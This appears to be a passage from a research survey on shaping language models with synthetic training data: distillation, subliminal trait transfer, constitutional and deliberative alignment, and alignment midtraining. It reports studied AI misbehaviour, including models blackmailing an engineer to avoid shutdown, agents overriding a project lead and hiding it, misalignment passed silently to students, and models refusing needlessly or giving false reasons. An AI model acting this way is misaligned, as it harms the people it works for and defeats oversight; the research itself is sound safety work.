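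DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, showed how much a student could gain from longer and more focused answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a base model with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct final answers and a fixed format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek then used a few thousand example conversations, more reinforcement learning and a round of SFT to make the model's answers more readable and more useful outside mathematics and code.

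DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's answers, and these surpassed the ordinary chat versions of the same models at reasoning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that this worked better than giving a small model the same reinforcement learning as R1. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen and 70-billion-parameter Llama models both beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and coding tasks.

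These students learned by copying whole answers, the method that had given disappointing results in 2023. This time the answers contained pages of working, so a student could learn the steps as well as the conclusion. The project also concentrated on reasoning, where narrow imitation had already shown promise, and the newer base models had trained on far more text than the original LLaMA. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, but style can't explain the improvement, because a confident tone doesn't raise a score in a mathematics competition.

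Gudibande and colleagues found that students also copy some of their teacher's behavior. Models trained on more ChatGPT answers produced less toxic text and declined questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. These changes were welcome, but a student can also acquire unwanted traits.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case in 2025, which they named subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the standard experiment, which has four steps:

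1. The researchers give a model a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) such as "You love cats." This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher writes thousands of number sequences, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt, trains on 10,000 of the sequences.
4. The researchers ask this student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the teacher's animal.

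After training only on numbers, the student names that animal more often than before. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) used 30,000 number lists for each animal, and their Llama 3.1 8B students chose the target animal almost every time. Other researchers have produced the effect with code and written reasoning. The student may also pick up other traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested 30 favourite colours, students often became more likely to name related colours as well.

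The trait affects the teacher's numbers, even though they look unrelated to it. A system prompt about cats shifts the teacher's activations, the values it computes as it processes text, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same weights can reproduce those choices by learning the same shift, which also changes its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. They also added each animal's shift directly to the model, but for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, this never changed its stated favourite. Those preferences didn't pass to students either.

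Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers carry a meaning that people might recognise. A cat-loving model might write more nines, for example, because cats are said to have nine lives. If transfer depended on such associations, damaging the model's weights should weaken transfer. When the researchers added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student, transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times in Llama. This suggests that the signal depends largely on accidental quirks of a particular set of weights, which would explain why traits usually don't transfer to a different model.

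Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions a training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. The effect did not appear in their experiments with models that started from different weights, so shared starting weights seemed necessary.

Later work has shown that they help a great deal but aren't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students, varying what each shared with its teacher. They counted a clear transfer when a student was more likely to name the target animal than every control student was. The control students' numbers came from a teacher without the preference.

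| What teacher and student share | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
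| Pythia and OLMo paired with each other | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. So the table shows that transfer between different models is possible, but it's a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a commercial model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as ordinary SFT prompts do.

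Researchers still disagree about which tokens transmit a teacher's traits to the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the transfer to a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. In their experiments, leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the transfer. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) left out the first such token in each example. The student kept 55% of the effect with 10,000 examples and 84% with 60,000, so the remaining tokens must also contribute a good deal.

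In Pythia, much of the signal seems to lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues took number lists from a model with no preference and replaced each number with a random draw, matching only the biased teacher's number frequencies. Pythia students trained on these lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. Results also conflict on whether transfer occurs when researchers train all the weights instead of a small added set. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three larger models, while Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia.

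### When the trait is harmful

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, ran similar tests with harmful behaviour instead of a fondness for cats. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad answers about medicine or sport to make misaligned teachers. After using another model to remove misaligned answers from the teachers' text, they trained unmodified copies of Llama as students on harmless prompts, with each of the three losses. The table shows how often the students then gave coherent but misaligned answers. For comparison, the rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

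| Training method | Prompts on many subjects | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy reverse KL | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Forward KL | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The results for prompts on many subjects may overstate the subliminal effect, because those prompts include requests for advice, and slightly bad advice could have passed the filter. This is much less likely with mathematics prompts, where misalignment rates were still well above 6.7%. In another test, the student trained on the maths dataset's own reference solutions, so the teacher's only influence was through its token probabilities. The misalignment rate was still 21.8%.

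A misaligned teacher can misalign a student even when the student writes all its own training text, which developers might assume is safe. Askin and colleagues also filtered misaligned answers out of the student's writing during on-policy training, using a different model, Qwen3 14B. This discarded 15% to 20% of the answers, but the student ended up as misaligned as it did without the filter. Switching to an aligned teacher, even without filtering, brought misaligned students back close to their original behaviour with all three losses.

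### Where Gemini's traits come from

These experiments gave a teacher a trait on purpose. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied where traits come from in the company's own Gemini models. It compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through SFT after pretraining with the finished models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The SFT-only models behaved much like the finished ones across tests of alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task, along with 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

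The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits. They had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini. Reinforcement learning could still be an original source, because a teacher can acquire a trait through reinforcement learning and then pass it on through the SFT answers it writes.

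A second set of experiments tested whether the teacher's answers were responsible. Google DeepMind chose 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times. The prompts stayed the same each time, but the answers came from different sources: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1, or the original Olmo dataset, whose answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team then measured three traits:

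- Date confusion means doubting that the year is really 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
- Blackmail means threatening someone in a contrived test where the model, acting as an agent, has the opportunity to do so.
- Negative emotion means expressing distress after a user repeatedly says that the model's answers are wrong.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the answers came from the other sources. The prompts were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference. Negative emotion fell when the team used Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's own, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

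The team then looked for the answers that mattered most. They guessed that date confusion came from the 734 prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and that blackmail came from the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. These are about 7% and 5% of the 10,000 prompts. For each trait, they changed only the matching group:

| Answers in the matching group | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
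|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Present |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo | Absent |

Switching the teacher on 5% to 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A likely explanation is that without the 734 date prompts, the student has few examples of how to treat a date, so it extrapolates from Gemini's other 9,266 answers and keeps the trait. Switching the teacher gives the student examples of different behaviour. The team couldn't tell whether the student infers a whole Gemini-like character from the remaining answers or just generalises from milder signs of the same trait.

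The student's blackmail came from more parts of the training data than its date confusion did. The student blackmailed more often when the team used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset and Olmo's answers for all the others. Gemini or Olmo had refused each of those 89 prompts, which made up less than 1% of the data.

The team counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning, even though the trait survived a filter. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, and the classic effect depends on shared starting weights. The students were also less confused about dates than their teachers but blackmailed more often, whereas direct copying of a teacher's traits should have given a more consistent pattern. Finally, date and roleplay prompts were important to the result, but in subliminal learning the data needs no connection to the trait.

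The argument from starting weights has weakened since June, because Tang and colleagues have shown that some transfer can occur between models with different starting weights. But that transfer was usually small, so ordinary generalisation from related answers remains the better explanation for Gemini.

### Patterns that no single example shows

A student can also learn a behavior that is harmless in each example and becomes a problem only when it occurs too often. Google DeepMind used synthetic conversations to train Gemini 3 Flash to have certain positive traits. One trait was "appropriate agency", for which the team generated examples of the model asking for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

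A filter that checks examples one at a time can't catch this, so the team built a tool that looks at the whole dataset. It uses a language model to scan the examples for recurring structures, groups similar ones, and then rates the data to measure how common each pattern is. The team used the tool to investigate why a model had become worse at handling users with delusions. They found that too many training answers began by validating the user's feelings, which can easily lead to accepting whatever the user believes.

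The team tested that explanation by removing the examples that opened with emotional validation and training the model again. In a separate run, they removed examples that began with a direct verdict on the user's premise. Each pattern had appeared in more than 20% of the data.

| Pattern removed | Share of answers before | Share of answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with a verdict | 52% | 41% |
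| Opening with emotional validation | 26% | 20% |

Removing the flagged examples left nearly four-fifths of each habit. Some of what remained may have come from pretraining or other SFT data, and some may have spread from the remaining synthetic answers, as date confusion did. Removing the validating openings also didn't make the model any less likely to confirm a user's delusions, so the team's explanation was probably wrong. A developer who looked only at the delusion scores would not have noticed that the model's style had changed.

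## Example conversations written from a constitution

A teacher model that answers prompts without guidance passes on its existing habits. A developer who wants different habits can write down how the model should behave and why, then have a model turn that document into example conversations. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model spec.

### Answer, critique, revise

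Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without paying people to label harmful answers. Human labels had caused a problem in their previous assistant, which often refused to discuss controversial subjects because crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies. For the new method they started with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything. The supervised half of the method works like this:

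1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. When a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. A script asks the model to identify what is harmful in its answer. The model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The script asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model now advises against the idea.
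4. The critique and rewrite are repeated until there are four revisions. Each round uses one of 16 written principles, picked at random.
5. Each revision is paired with the original prompt as a training example. The critiques and principles are left out.

Crowd workers had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335. Each prompt had four revisions, giving about 731,000 examples. To keep the trained model useful, Bai and colleagues added the helpful model's ordinary answers to 135,296 human-written requests, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the examples.

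The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness score from a reward model trained on human judgements, but lowered the helpfulness score. Crowd workers judged the student less harmful than the purely helpful model, but more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues therefore trained the student further with reinforcement learning on AI preference labels.

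Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models did worse this way, but large models did about as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Most of the benefit in large models therefore seems to come from rewriting the answer to follow a principle. They kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

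### Answering with the rules, training without them

In Constitutional AI, the student never reads the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this as a weakness, because the student has to work out the rules from examples. OpenAI's alternative is for reasoning models. It starts with a model trained to be helpful but given no safety data, and its SFT stage has four steps:

1. Put the safety rules for the relevant kind of request in the system prompt.
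2. Have the model reason about the request, referring to the rules, and then answer.
3. Score the result with a reward model that can also read the rules, and discard poor examples.
4. Delete the rules from the prompt and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.

Let c be the rules, x the request, and y the reasoning and answer. The model generates y from both c and x, then is trained to minimise −log p(y | x), which omits c. It learns to write without the rules what it would have written with them, much as Cursor trained Composer to work without its hints. Because the reasoning quotes and applies the rules, the model learns their content as well as the behaviour they require.

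In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, resisted more attempts to get around its safety training than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 was also trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the SFT stage.

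In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) examined the SFT stage separately, using seven open reasoning models as teachers and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had led to an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time. On the unsafe answers, the students' token probabilities were also closer to those they had before this training, which suggests that they retained their old behaviour and sometimes reverted to it. The results may not apply to o1, because OpenAI's models learn from their own reasoning, while these students learned from the reasoning of other models.

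A developer could leave the rules in the system prompt permanently, but long rules take computing time on every request and may lose their influence in a long conversation. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used small open models to compare prompting with training. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, on examples of an assistant following Claude's constitution. They then put passages from old books between the system prompt and a harmful request. The adapters kept working as the passages got longer, but written safety instructions became less effective, and eventually the model resisted harmful requests less with the instructions than without them.

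The rules can also be badly designed. OpenAI originally instructed the model to either comply or refuse, which made its decision depend heavily on how a request was worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes o3 refusing an openly malicious question about lighting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, then giving the same information in full to a user whose purpose was unclear. OpenAI kept the SFT recipe but changed the instructions so that the model could also choose a "safe completion", which gives general guidance without operational detail.

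### Correct behaviour with and without reasons

Both methods were developed mainly for conversations in which a user asks for something harmful. In 2025, Anthropic tested its models as agents in fictional companies, where they could read and send email. Some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did this in up to 96% of runs.

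*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same research, traces the problem mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. It behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

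The researchers first tried training on scenarios that resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI agent a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent behaved properly and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

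Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering Gemini's SFT data often gave similarly disappointing results. Choosing Claude's transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic then used for post-training worked even worse than using a judge model. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging proper conduct in these situations.

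They then changed how the answers were written. While generating them, they added instructions to the system prompt, and removed those instructions before training. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The results were far better:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
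|---|---|---|
| No added data | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers that also reason about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In a transcript written without the added instructions, an agent that manages fishing-boat repairs weighs its goals and declines to sabotage a competitor. In a transcript written with them, a security agent considers altering unfair performance figures, decides that this would be falsification, and plans to argue openly against how the figures are used. Both agents behave acceptably, but the student model can learn more from the second transcript about the reasons for behaving that way.

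This reasoning appears in the visible answer because the researchers had turned off Claude's separate thinking stage. They conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because the added instructions also asked for openness and deference to people, which probably changed the agents' actions as well as their explanations.

Removing the instructions before training isn't always best. One variant trained the student on conversations in which the system prompt told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, but the answers were highly aligned. This lowered the misalignment rate further, perhaps because the student learned to behave well under pressure to misbehave.

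### The advice dataset

In the 3-million-token set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one transcript, the user is a cybersecurity architect for a power grid. Staff must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The architect asks how far to raise the 10% limit. Claude declines to name a number, explains why the people responsible for the grid should choose it, and suggests ways to speed up approval without weakening oversight.

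The pipeline that produced these conversations has six steps:

1. Break the constitution into sections small enough for separate prompts to address.
2. Generate situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude revise the prompt to make it more realistic. The guidance notes that real users seldom introduce themselves by name or supply so much background.
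5. Generate an answer, with a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

Kutasov and colleagues left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2%, too close to the full pipeline's 1% to count as a difference. Without step 6, it was 19%, little better than with no added data.

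The answers from step 5 were already generated with a system prompt, and in the test-like scenarios a system prompt had been enough to lower the rate to 3%. The final rewrite may matter more for advice because the student has to apply what it learns to a very different situation, and a sensible answer may not contain enough of the underlying principle. The experiment doesn't show which changes in the rewrite made the difference.

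Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote this data and was trained on it, so the improvement didn't come from a more capable teacher. When the model could see the constitution and revise its responses, it could behave better than it did by default, and training made that behavior more common. Drawing on their experience with Gemini, Google DeepMind researchers similarly advise developers on a budget to reserve their best model for critique and rewriting, because a model's rewrite of a bad answer can be better than its own first attempt.

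Lowet and Kurzeja tested whether any careful, well-edited advice would work as well as advice based on a constitution. They had Claude Opus 5 produce two sets of about 18,000 documents, a mixture of advice conversations and stories, through almost identical pipelines. One set was based on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that contained no moral values. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, adapters trained on the constitution set almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in an agentic test. They also made the model more resistant to harmful requests, although the training data contained none. Adapters trained on the handbook set made it less resistant.

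The moral content therefore seems to matter, at least in small models, though the advice was mixed with stories, so its separate contribution is unclear. Subtracting the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter gave the best protection overall, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made the model worse at coding and using tools.

### What a zero score is worth

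Training on scenarios that resemble a test can teach a model how to behave in that kind of scenario without fixing the underlying problem. Its score improves, and the developer loses a way of detecting the problem. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence of this when their test-like data lowered the blackmail rate but didn't improve results on a broader automated assessment that used other situations. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall result on that assessment, ahead of the model trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

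Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

The advice data only partly answers this objection. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations they haven't tested. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning tasks reward cheating. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, and they have no systematic evidence on larger ones.

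Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for and found failures in other scenarios. In one, the project lead at a fictional AI laboratory has overruled an agent's ethical objection to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both models told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

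A model trained to reason about its values might be more likely to act on them when it should defer to people. But GPT-5.5, from a different company, also intervened openly in 7 runs, so Anthropic's training may not be the cause. Because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and refined this scenario partly on Opus 4.5, the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The results do show that a model can score zero for blackmail and still override the people it works for.

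### Training Gemini for chosen traits

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to reproduce this kind of result in a Gemini model. The team started with a list of desirable traits. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a user prompt to test each trait, answered it with the trait in its system prompt, and refined the answer in a separate conversation. The team removed poor and repetitive examples, deleted the system prompts, and trained Gemini 3 Flash on the conversations. In some runs, the team had also trained it on documents about Gemini's traits.

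The training conversations each contained one request for advice and one answer. All four safety tests were out-of-distribution, meaning that they were unlike the training examples:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Delusion validation | Act as a therapist while another model plays a client with escalating delusions |
| ODCV | Complete a task with tools when breaking a rule would improve its performance |
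| Agentic misalignment | Handle company email when its goal or its autonomy is under threat |
| Audit agents | Keep to a trait for five turns while another model adapts its attempts to break it |

The chat data improved results on all four tests, by amounts that Google DeepMind describes as mild to significant, and general ability stayed about the same. The team used the audit test to guide its choice of methods, so the other three are better evidence of generalisation.

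A reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that a model might learn to talk like a good AI while acting differently. ODCV and the agentic misalignment test partly address this objection, because both involve actions as well as words. A harder test would check whether good behaviour survives extensive reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching goals. Kutasov and colleagues found that better-aligned versions of Claude remained better aligned through further reinforcement learning, but the tasks were chosen to discourage harmful behaviour, so the training put little pressure on the models' good behaviour.

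Google DeepMind also compared SFT with preference training. For each prompt, the preferred answer came from Gemini with the trait in its system prompt, and the rejected answer from Gemini without it. Direct preference optimization rewards the student for widening the gap between them. Its loss depends on

log(p(a) / p₀(a)) − log(p(b) / p₀(b)),

where a is the preferred answer, b is the rejected one, p is the student's probability and p₀ its probability before training. Suppose the good answer becomes half as likely and the bad one a hundred times less likely. The expression rises from 0 to log 50, or about 3.9, which counts as progress even though the student now gives the good answer less often. In practice, the student mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely instead of making the preferred ones more likely. A bounded version of the method fixed this and sometimes did slightly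 better than SFT. But the gains were inconsistent and the training was harder to keep stable, so the team decided that it wasn't worth the trouble.

### Mixing in ordinary conversations

If every training example calls for a trait, the student can learn to display it everywhere. Google DeepMind explains that such a student can reduce its loss by always showing the trait, without learning to recognise when it fits. This led Gemini to ask for clarification when given the question "What is 1+1?".

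The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of spread. Some tasks in Beam's training data required an agent to ask a customer for missing information. After training on them, the model asked unnecessary questions in unrelated conversations, and its developers had to penalise this in a later stage.

Google DeepMind mixed the synthetic conversations with the ordinary SFT data, because training on the synthetic data alone, after ordinary SFT, was much more likely to make the model behave strangely. The model also sometimes became worse at using tools, because the synthetic conversations contained no tool use. This can inflate a safety score, since a model that can no longer use a tool may give a false reason for not using it, and a judge can mistake that for a principled refusal.

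A broader mixture doesn't make every side effect predictable. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four base models separately on each of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, using synthetic conversations, and repeated the experiment with preference pairs for 49 of the values. They measured how training on one value affected the others in situations where two values conflicted. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effect. Comparing the model's internal activations as it applied each value raised the correlation to 0.45. A developer who adds a principle to a constitution therefore can't tell from the wording alone which other behaviours will change.

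### Whether people should write the data

In these recipes, people choose the principles and models write nearly all the moral reasoning. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* that developers should pay people to write it instead. Scholars and moral thinkers from different traditions would explain in detail how they would handle hard cases, or play the assistant in long recorded conversations. The writer argues that model-written text is less varied and has recognisable habits of style, while people could supply the real range of human moral thought. The writer suggests collecting at least two gigabytes of text and keeping some back for testing.

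The complaint about style has some support. Google DeepMind's scan found such habits in its synthetic answers, and Anthropic had to give Claude detailed guidance to make its invented users sound human. But leaving out that guidance made no clear difference to misalignment, so an artificial style may do little harm on this kind of test. Anthropic's results also show that a model can write useful moral reasoning when it has a good document to work from. Human judgement isn't necessarily better, since crowd workers rewarded evasive answers.

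None of these experiments compared human-written and model-written reasoning on the same dilemmas, so the proposal's main claim remains untested. A test might be affordable. Anthropic's 3 million tokens of advice come to roughly 2.25 million words, which would cost about $450,000 if skilled writers earned $100 an hour and wrote 500 words in that time. At the same rate, two gigabytes of English, or around 330 million words, would cost about $67 million.

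People could also supply the approach and leave the wording to a model. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tries this by giving a model a user's situation and a rationale reconstructed from a person's reply, then having the model write its own advice. The rationale is a guess at what the person was thinking. A developer who wanted the actual reasoning would have to ask people to write it down, though their notes could be much shorter than a finished answer.

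## Documents that tell a model what it is and why

Example conversations show a model what to do one case at a time. Developers can also use articles, reports and stories that describe an AI behaving as they want and explain its reasons. In synthetic document training, one model writes thousands of these documents, and another trains on them as if they were ordinary web pages, usually before it learns to chat. Researchers also call the method synthetic document finetuning or, when the aim is good behaviour, alignment midtraining.

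Training uses the same loss as pretraining, and the method relies on the model later applying to itself what it has read. Suppose hundreds of documents describe an assistant that tells people plainly when two medicines interact, because people can't avoid a risk they haven't heard of. If chat training then puts the model in that assistant's role, it may warn a user about ibuprofen and lisinopril without having trained on a conversation about medicines. Researchers disagree about how reliably this happens.

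### From a short text to a large corpus

To get varied documents from Claude's constitution, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude work through four layers:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It splits each type into narrower ones, such as a French podcast that is sceptical about AI progress. This gives several thousand subtypes.
3. It drafts several documents of each subtype, with the constitution in front of it.
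4. A fresh copy of Claude reviews each draft and rewrites it.

The instructions forbid invented facts about the constitution or the world, dates, links, and overused names such as Chen and Sarah. They also require a range of opinions, so some of the documents criticise the constitution. But any quotation from Claude must fit the constitution, because a model trained on documents that show Claude behaving badly could learn that this is how it behaves.

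For *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) needed two sets of documents that differed only in the motive they described. They crossed 36 subject areas with 68 document types, and had a planning model choose titles, audiences and summaries without seeing either motive. Another model then wrote each planned document twice, once for each motive. A judge model rejected documents that misstated the rules, reasoned wrongly from them or didn't read naturally. A script then removed near-copies and any document that repeated twelve words in a row from the rules. About 81% of the documents remained.

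Developers often mix the finished documents with ordinary pretraining text so that the model keeps its general abilities. In this case, the mix was in equal parts. They then give the model chat training, sometimes followed by training on examples of the behaviour the documents describe.

### Documents compared with chats

The same information could go into conversations in which a user asks the assistant about its values. Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats by converting several sets of documents into chats. For every style of document, models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer details about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions, where the model had to respond in line with the constitution, not just recall facts about it.

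Their explanation is that a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, so it already treats that kind of text as a source of knowledge. Chats mostly teach it how to use those facts. If the assistant in a training chat describes a constitution that the model has never read, the model might learn the facts, or that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself. Gudibande and colleagues gave a similar warning about imitating ChatGPT's factual answers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents work better.

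Documents also did better than chat examples in a test of values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model either on about 3,000 documents that treat animal welfare as part of competent work, or on questions with compassionate answers. On a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on answers scored 40%. However, the documents contained about 5.1 million tokens on the subject and the answers only 0.19 million, because in chat training the model learns only from the assistant's words. The document-trained model might have scored higher because it had 27 times as much text to learn from, whatever the format. Its advantage also disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated chat examples.

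### Pretraining on stories of well-behaved AIs

Web text contains a lot about AIs that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion more, varying only the text about AI.

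The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developer's specification or secretly to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar material, and 1,503 from textbooks. For each article question, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the aligned option, and about as many in which it chose the misaligned one. The documents included news stories, research papers and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The textbook questions had no matching documents.

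| Text used in pretraining and midtraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The fall from 45% to 9% came partly from training on situations from the test. The fall from 40% to 6% is better evidence, although those questions had the same two-option format and covered similar dangers.

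Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same SFT and preference training, based on Olmo 3's recipe. With a system prompt telling it to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one.

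The documents can be added late in training. When the researchers added only about 500 million tokens of them after midtraining, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on about eleven times as many throughout. Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so the researchers couldn't measure chance variation between runs. The models were also too small for agentic tests, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning.

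### Explaining a behaviour before demonstrating it

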